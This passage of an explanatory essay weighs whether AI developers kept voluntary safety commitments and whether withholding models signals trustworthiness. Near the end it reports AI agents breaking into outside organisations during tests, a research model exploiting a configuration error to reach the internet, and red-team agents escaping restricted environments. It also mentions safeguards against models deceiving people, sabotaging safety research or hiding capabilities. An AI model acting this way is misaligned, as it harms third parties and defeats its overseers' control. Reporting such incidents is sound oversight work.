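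A listing also benefits outsiders, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, which makes the document more reliable than a blog post. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission. That warning will make it harder for shareholders to complain if the company holds back a dangerous model.

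Yet Mowshowitz finds that the same prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The founders' special share can protect them from shareholders who want faster growth, but not from a competitor that releases a better model.

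## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety promises?

A developer can promise to be careful even when its rivals are moving faster, and the largest developers have made many such promises since 2023, some to governments and others in their own policies. Keeping these voluntary commitments would be good evidence of integrity, especially when it meant giving something up.

### How to score a promise

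A promise must be specific for anyone to check whether it was kept. In 2023, AI companies told the White House they were committed to "protecting children". Almost any company could claim to have kept that promise, because it does not specify any actions. A promise to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025 can be checked, because it has a specific action and a deadline.

Outsiders also need to be able to see what the company did. Anyone can look for a framework on a website, but outsiders cannot check which employees can copy a model's weights. Somebody also has to decide the doubtful cases. A company that judges itself can choose whichever reading of its promise suits it, while a watchdog group attracts attention by finding violations, so it may favor stricter readings.

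Simply counting broken promises would be unfair to companies that commit to specific numbers, because no one can show that a company has broken a promise as vague as "we will act responsibly."

### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

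In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

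OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Anthropic scored 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50 each, and six others between 37 and 47. Apple came last with 13. The average was 53 per cent, so the researchers answered "yes" about 256 times out of 480. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

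| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and where they fail | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
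| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the protection of model weights because it records Palantir, a data analysis company, as scoring 0 per cent in one place and 100 per cent in another. This commitment ranks last on either average. It is also one of the most important, since a thief who has a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

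The top score, for marking audio and images as AI-generated, is inflated because many companies got full marks for making no models that produce them. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still higher than the score for any other commitment.

These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A "no" means the researchers found no adequate public document. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. OpenAI, for example, lost a point for insider threats but may well have had a programme it did not describe.

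The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent therefore doesn't mean it kept 83 per cent of its promises.

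The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about it and whether they would have done the same without it.

### The Seoul commitments

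Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. They promised to publish a safety framework and to set in advance the thresholds at which risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if their safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

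Many companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework, which was the easiest of these promises to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, graded the original sixteen companies. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that none got higher than a B- and six got an F.

By December 2025, the number of companies with a published framework had risen to twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one. Going by METR's lists, they were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, along with IBM and Samsung, which had published other kinds of safety document. Two years after Seoul, Mistral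 and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework.

A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

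The frameworks were especially weak on who makes decisions. The companies had promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for keeping their commitments (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, hosted by the Emerging Technology Observatory). Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks did not name an executive in charge of risk, and that seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so nobody could show that a company had broken its promise by continuing.

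Aviation and nuclear power are demanding standards for such a young industry, since their safety rules developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the low scores. But they also calculated that a company matching its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could have promised far more just by copying what others had already done. Like the White House study, these scores do not measure conduct, and a company may be more careful than its document suggests or may ignore what it wrote.

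### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their promises. The institute, a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports, safety tests run by outsiders, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts, most of them academics, graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades in each of six areas, then averaged those results to get each company's overall grade.

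| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | D |
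| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | D- |

The companies scored worst on existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other companies failed.

The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are true. It could not assess how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A company that publishes little may get a worse grade than its safety work deserves. The experts could also weigh the evidence however they liked, so two experts who agreed on the facts could give different grades.

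Some of the criteria reflect the institute's own views. One of the ten measures of information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company may reasonably disagree with that call. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

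A low grade therefore doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Mistral could keep every promise it has made and still fail, and Anthropic could come first after withdrawing an important one. The Future of Life Institute's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has started to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

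All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, which include a pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control. That pledge is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets a company carry on because its competitors are doing so. The companies could reply that they are allowed to choose their own thresholds, and that an extra risk is easier to tolerate if a rival would create it anyway. But if that is what they meant, the pledge was much weaker than it sounded.

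### Promises that companies have kept

Developers have kept some of their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI safety institute test their models, as part of their White House commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Other companies could easily do the same.

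Outsiders can easily track whether companies keep some smaller promises. In August 2024, Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. It promised to log later changes and has done so, although the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published versions omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI published its prompts in 2025 and said it would update them regularly, after unauthorised changes had led its chatbot Grok to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, xAI had not updated the published prompts since the previous December.

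Most of these promises were easy to keep, and some helped to sell products. But Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. The company had ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its position was less clear after a strike in the American campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about Anthropic's possible role, Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A developer that doesn't know how a customer uses its model cannot be sure that the customer is respecting its limits.

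Public evidence also misses many promises, both kept and broken. If a company quietly protects its model weights well or cancels a dangerous experiment, nobody writes about it, and a quietly skipped test may go unreported too. Watchdogs mostly find violations by comparing one public document with another, so they are more likely to catch a company that publishes a lot.

### Disputes over what a promise meant

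OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including High and, above it, Critical. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that label. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, so the label was a precaution.

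The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's new law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of cyber capability, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released a model that had reached that level without these safeguards.

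OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report. It also said the model had been through its full testing process, and that its internal safety advisers had confirmed the conclusion about independence.

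OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can do little on its own has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company admits that it has no definitive test for long-range independence and relies on indirect ones. The Midas Project adds that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international tests of independent work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The timing also counts against OpenAI, which could have clarified any unclear wording before it had a finished model that depended on the answer.

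California's Attorney General could settle the legal question, but the office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny any investigation. No independent body was responsible for deciding what the framework required before the model came out.

Google had a similar dispute that month. Its framework promises new safety evaluations when an update makes a model materially better. On 12 February it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that the new version scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

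The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that extra tests had shown the new version to be safe. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher suspects from the timing and the scores that Deep Think was already running on this new model, though she has not proved it. If she is right, the public used the model for seven days before its documentation appeared. Google may have tested it properly, but during that week outsiders had only the spokesperson's statements as evidence.

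xAI's case is simpler because it had committed itself to a number. It published a full framework in August 2025, six months late by the Seoul timetable. Under one of its rules, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control is, if anything, a greater danger with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent and so met the requirement by a single point. xAI deserves some credit for choosing a figure that anyone could check, which most developers have avoided. But a company that exempts a model from its limit within a week has not given outsiders much reason to rely on it.

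Gallagher's organisation exists to find such violations, and its accounts of these disputes read as arguments against the companies. But the companies did not deny the main facts in their replies. OpenAI agreed that it had not applied the extra safeguards, and xAI agreed that its model was over the limit, but both argued that the rule did not cover the case.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge

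Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised that if a model reached certain levels of capability, Anthropic would either have certain safeguards in place or pause. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly changed the policy, removing the promise to pause from version 3.0.

Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a pause, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also added regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel still rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed in the industry and liked its provisions for outside review, though one member thought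 the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic has given two main reasons. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying it no longer felt that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while rivals raced ahead. If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, the most capable models would soon come from companies that may be less careful. Gan's model of the race supports part of this argument, because in that model one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

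The other reason concerns safety testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A test result above the threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so everybody at the company had a motive to hope for a result below it. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements because of this, but his account implies that a strict promise can make a company's own safety tests less reliable.

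Anthropic could have used outside testers to deal with that pressure without dropping the pledge. The argument about competitors is also weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a pledge to pause matters most when rivals continue development. If the company intended to pause only when its business could bear it, customers, employees and legislators who took the pledge at face value had misunderstood it.

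Thomas is more sympathetic and writes that competition left Anthropic no choice, though it would be more accurate to say that the alternative was very expensive. His view fits his proposal for an industry body with compulsory membership, which would bind all developers at once. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* is harsher, describing the rewrite as part of a trend in which frontier companies weaken their commitments as the profits at stake grow. It concludes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a robust commitment against releasing a model that it considers highly dangerous.

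Anthropic announced and explained the change, which was more honest than secretly ignoring a threshold. But people who relied on the pledge ended up in the same position as if Anthropic had broken it. A promise that a company can withdraw at any time is useful mainly as a description of what its leaders currently intend.

The law does little about this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, points out that California's statute lets companies change their safety plans as needed. Gallagher reports that Anthropic did not submit its Responsible Scaling Policy under that statute. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate, thinner document that defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy were therefore never legally enforceable.

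### How quickly companies disclosed break-ins by their own agents

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests run by the agents' developers. A developer in this position has embarrassing information that others urgently need. One way to judge its candour is to compare the dates when it learned of the break-in, told the victims and told the public.

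OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). The press was discussing OpenAI's part in the attack by 25 July. Based on these dates, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover what its agents had done, and then at most five days to tell the public. Because the longer delay was in discovering the problem, OpenAI's failure was more one of ability than of honesty.

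OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside reports by METR and another outside group, Redwood Research. This was considerably more than the law required. But such a report does not settle whether the model had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, which prescribes safeguards that must be in place before development can continue. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that it appeared to have done so, and Johnston thought so too. The first model OpenAI classified as Critical was GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI itself decided when its promise applied.

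Anthropic followed on 30 July, announcing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest break-in about three months after it happened. Slow detection, slow disclosure or both could explain the delay. Anthropic's monitoring was poor if it didn't know until July, but if it already knew in the spring, it was less candid than OpenAI.

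Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The disclosure probably shows both that the company kept looking and reported what it found, and that its July account was incomplete.

The date a company found out is the hardest of the three to check, because it usually comes from the company itself. Victims can sometimes supply a date, as Hugging Face did when it went public before OpenAI had identified its agents. But a victim that never notices a break-in depends entirely on the developer to report it. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may not help much, because the law defines incidents narrowly. If an agent breaks into a company's computers and nobody is hurt, the developer will often still be able to decide when to disclose it.

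## Is withholding a model evidence that a developer can be trusted?

Promises are easy to make, so people often judge how careful a developer is by its restraint, meaning whether it has withheld, delayed, paused or restricted a model it could have trained further or released. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some people took this as a sign that the company was responsible, while others took it as advertising.

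People may conclude from a developer's decision to withhold a model that the model is dangerous, that the company is careful, or that self-regulation works in general. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. A model withheld by a careful company may turn out to be harmless, and a reckless company may withhold a dangerous model because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. Even if the model is dangerous and the company is careful, the public is safe only if other developers with similar models withhold them too. If five developers each have such a model, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

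### Why restraint has to cost something

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that employers who cannot observe ability can use a degree to identify able workers, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able workers find it harder to get. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, and employers pay 2 to people with a degree and 1 to everyone else. Getting the degree takes time and effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. An able worker who gets the degree is left with 1.25, more than the 1 she would earn without it. A less able worker would be left with only 0.5, so he doesn't get the degree.

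Employers would learn nothing from a degree that cost every worker the same, however expensive it was. Similarly, a costly signal of good intentions is an act that would be too expensive for someone without them.

Withholding a model costs a careful company and an opportunistic one about the same in lost sales, but the careful company also values preventing harm. Suppose withholding costs either company 300 million dollars in sales and brings publicity worth 100 million. The opportunistic company would lose a net 200 million by withholding, so it releases the model. A careful company that would pay 400 million to prevent the harm withholds it. But if publicity and high prices for exclusive access bring in 350 million, both companies withhold, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much a company lost after counting everything it gained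 by withholding.

### How far one decision should change a person's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much outsiders can learn from a developer's decision to withhold a model. In an example with invented numbers, 200 developers have dangerous models, and 100 of them are careful and 100 are opportunists. Careful developers withhold 80 per cent of the time and opportunists 40 per cent, so 80 careful developers and 40 opportunists withhold. Before seeing what a developer does, an outsider should think it 50 per cent likely to be careful. After seeing it withhold, she should raise this to 80 in 120, or 67 per cent. If opportunists withhold only 10 per cent of the time, she should raise it to 80 in 90, or 89 per cent.

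| How often opportunists withhold | Chance the developer is careful if it withholds | Chance the developer is careful if it releases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 10% | 89% | 18% |

The answer also depends on what a person believed beforehand. In the middle row, someone who initially thought that 20 per cent of developers were careful would put the chance that this company is careful at only 33 per cent. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same decision and still disagree about whether the company is probably careful.

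Nobody knows the real percentages, but when a developer withholds a model, outsiders can at least ask how likely an opportunist would have been to do the same.

### Four kinds of cost

In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner on how governments and companies can credibly show what they intend to do with AI. It describes four ways of making a signal costly.

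| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Registering algorithms, building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, as the commitment continues | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some of the money back | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

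A public pledge to pause ties a company's hands, because breaking it should hurt the company's reputation. But such a pledge can be weakly binding, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its own. Holding back a finished model is closer to an installment cost, since the company loses sales every month it waits.

*Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude model as an example of installment costs. Anthropic had a working version in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a rush to launch competing products. The report concludes that Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid encouraging companies to cut corners, and that this made its commitment to safety more credible.

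How much a delayed release reveals about a company's intentions depends on what the company expected to lose by it. In hindsight, Anthropic's loss looks large, because ChatGPT won a huge audience while Claude was unavailable. But in the summer of 2022, nobody had yet shown that many millions of people wanted a chatbot, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* similarly warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic was careful, but OpenAI started the race anyway.

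Toner was still on OpenAI's board when the report came out. Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic paper about how outsiders can understand the intentions of countries and companies. She has since said that, before the board dismissed Altman a few weeks later, he lied to other directors to try to remove her.

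Altman's concern was reasonable, because people pay particular attention when a director criticises her own company. But the dispute gives little reason to reject the report's analysis. If Toner's board seat biased her, it should have biased her towards OpenAI, and readers can check the reasoning about Claude without knowing her motives.

### How signals become less reliable

Even a good signal can stop working once people learn to imitate it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) explains this with examples from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator may jump high into the air, which is hard to fake because only an agile gazelle can do it. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours and get the same protection. The more imitators there are, the less reason a predator has to avoid bright frogs.

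Any company can announce that its model is too dangerous to release, whether or not that is true. A demonstration that the model can break into widely used software is harder to fake, especially if the people who maintain the software confirm the flaw. But the demonstration only helps to show that the model is dangerous. It doesn't show that the company can be trusted, because an opportunistic company could provide the same demonstration.

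Rewarding a signal can also weaken it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a well-known story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras to reduce their numbers, and people started breeding cobras to collect the money. If investors and journalists reward companies for withholding models, more opportunists will withhold them. In the worked example, if the share of opportunists who withhold rose from 10 to 80 per cent, the outsider's confidence would fall from 89 per cent back to its starting point of 50.

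Vague words make imitation easier. Rosenstock points out that customers will notice if a bag labelled 5 kilograms holds 2, but a seller can get away with slowly shrinking something sold by the "unit". "Withholding" a model is similarly vague, since it can mean keeping the model from everyone outside the company, selling it only to selected customers, or releasing a successor a few weeks late.

Rosenstock concludes that outsiders cannot detect intentions directly. Even if the people who announce a company's good intentions are sincere, outsiders learn little about what the company will do under commercial pressure. Patell and Guest (2026) identify two further problems in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state might behave well until it gains a large enough advantage,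 and a peaceful one might become aggressive when its leaders change. Both problems apply to companies too. A company that gives up 300 million dollars today may act differently when 300 billion is at stake or somebody else is in charge.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would misuse the model, which could write convincing fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI adopted a staged release in May, publishing progressively larger versions until it released the full model in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because similar models were already available.

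OpenAI gave up very little by withholding the model, because it was not yet selling AI models and the announcement brought it a lot of attention. Some researchers thought the decision was a sensible precaution, and others called it a publicity stunt. An opportunist could easily have done the same, so the decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI was careful.

There was also little evidence that withholding the model kept people from getting anything dangerous. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that others could easily replicate the work, and two recent graduates published their own version that August. But the absence of harm doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to be cautious, because a precaution against a 10 per cent risk may be worth taking even though it will turn out to be unnecessary nine times in ten. The staged release also gave OpenAI time to see how people used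 the smaller versions.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Congress that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. Other developers did not adopt it. They generally released their models after testing them and adding safeguards, so OpenAI's example did little to establish restraint across the industry.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through Project Glasswing. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations so that they could check important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers obtained a similar model.

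Anthropic offered far more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without catching it. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

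Those results came from Anthropic, but software maintainers had noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of Linux, said that AI-written security reports had suddenly stopped being obvious rubbish. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, wrote that he was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were talking about AI tools in general, so their accounts support the claim that AI had become good at finding flaws, but not the claim that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release.

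The security writer Davi Ottenheimer was unconvinced. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he points out that Anthropic's 244-page safety report on the model contains no count of the new flaws the model found. He later reviewed the figures Anthropic published for Glasswing. According to Ottenheimer, the model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6 per cent were real.

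That comes to about 1,590 real flaws, far fewer than the headline figure but still a lot. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in April that 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found had not been fixed. Releasing the model that month would have helped attackers find the same flaws before they were fixed, so Anthropic had good reason to call it dangerous.

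The decision's bearing on Anthropic's character is harder to judge. The company lost about two months of general sales of its best model. It also promised partners up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The free use probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it valued the computing time at the prices it charges.

Anthropic also had several possible reasons to hold the model back that had little to do with protecting the public:

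- **Publicity.** Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, describes how an alarming column about the model reached millions of *New York Times* readers. DeepLearning.AI's article sees elements of a publicity stunt and argues that Anthropic had little to lose as long as its model was ahead of competitors.
- **Exclusive access.** Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay 25 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and 125 per million of output. Going by the price comparisons in *Mythos Begets Fable*, another DeepLearning.AI article, this was about four times the price of Claude Opus 4.8.
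- **Scarce computing capacity.** A company short of computers would have trouble serving a large model to everyone. Jooyeol Kim, citing TechRadar, writes that Anthropic tightened peak-hour limits on Claude in March 2026, affecting about 7 per cent of users. This suggests that capacity was tight but does not show that it influenced the decision about Mythos Preview.
- **Liability.** If criminals had used the model to attack a bank or hospital, victims might have sued Anthropic, and its reputation would have suffered even if they lost.

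Anthropic may have acted for several of these reasons while also wanting to prevent harm. But together, these reasons might well have led an opportunist in its position to make the same choice, so the case is closer to the middle row of the worked example's table than to the bottom one.

### The critics of Mythos Preview

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a related model that cost about half as much as Mythos Preview and had classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the release as the last step in a routine he calls "scare, hype, release". He notes that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April announcement, and that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. He accuses them of using the same trick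 for seven years.

Part of this criticism is unfair. Anthropic had said in April that it would test new safeguards on a less risky model and then make models as capable as Mythos Preview widely available. The June release followed that plan, though this doesn't show whether two months gave defenders enough time. Marcus also observes that the world has not ended, but that is what people would expect if withholding the model had worked. Simon Willison agreed with Marcus that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement, but thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified.

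The link to GPT-2 is consistent with a concern about misuse that dates back to 2019, and also with having learned that announcing a model is too dangerous to release attracts attention. Marcus's argument weakens the case for trusting Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't show that the danger was invented.

After Anthropic weakened its safety policy, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. In her view, Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from existing AI. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data.

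Khlaaf has also called Anthropic's safeguard against helping people build nuclear weapons "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she argues that a filter for nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them. Anthropic can reply that it developed the filter with the US government's nuclear security agency, which knows what is secret, and that a model might assemble dangerous advice from public information. Outsiders can't easily settle this because the evidence is also secret.

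Khlaaf gives a good reason not to judge a company's general carefulness by its most publicised decision. A developer could take great care with one powerful model while doing too little about fraud committed with the models it already sells. Neither of her comments was about Mythos Preview, though, and her complaint about remote catastrophes doesn't fit that case very well, because the model found flaws in software that people use today.

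Restraint spread further after Mythos Preview than after GPT-2. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned in November 2026 to give only a small group of approved users a version of its latest model that refuses fewer hacking requests. Two leading developers now restrict access to their strongest hacking tools, which is some evidence that voluntary restraint can become normal. But two companies are not the whole industry, and OpenAI also had its own recent break-ins to worry about.

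### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would use the time to strengthen its defences.

The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for good results, and OpenAI's internal use of its most capable models. It therefore went further than the decisions about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, which restricted only people outside the companies.

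OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to escape undetected by its monitoring. It then blocked internet access for models in training and resumed work on 1 October.

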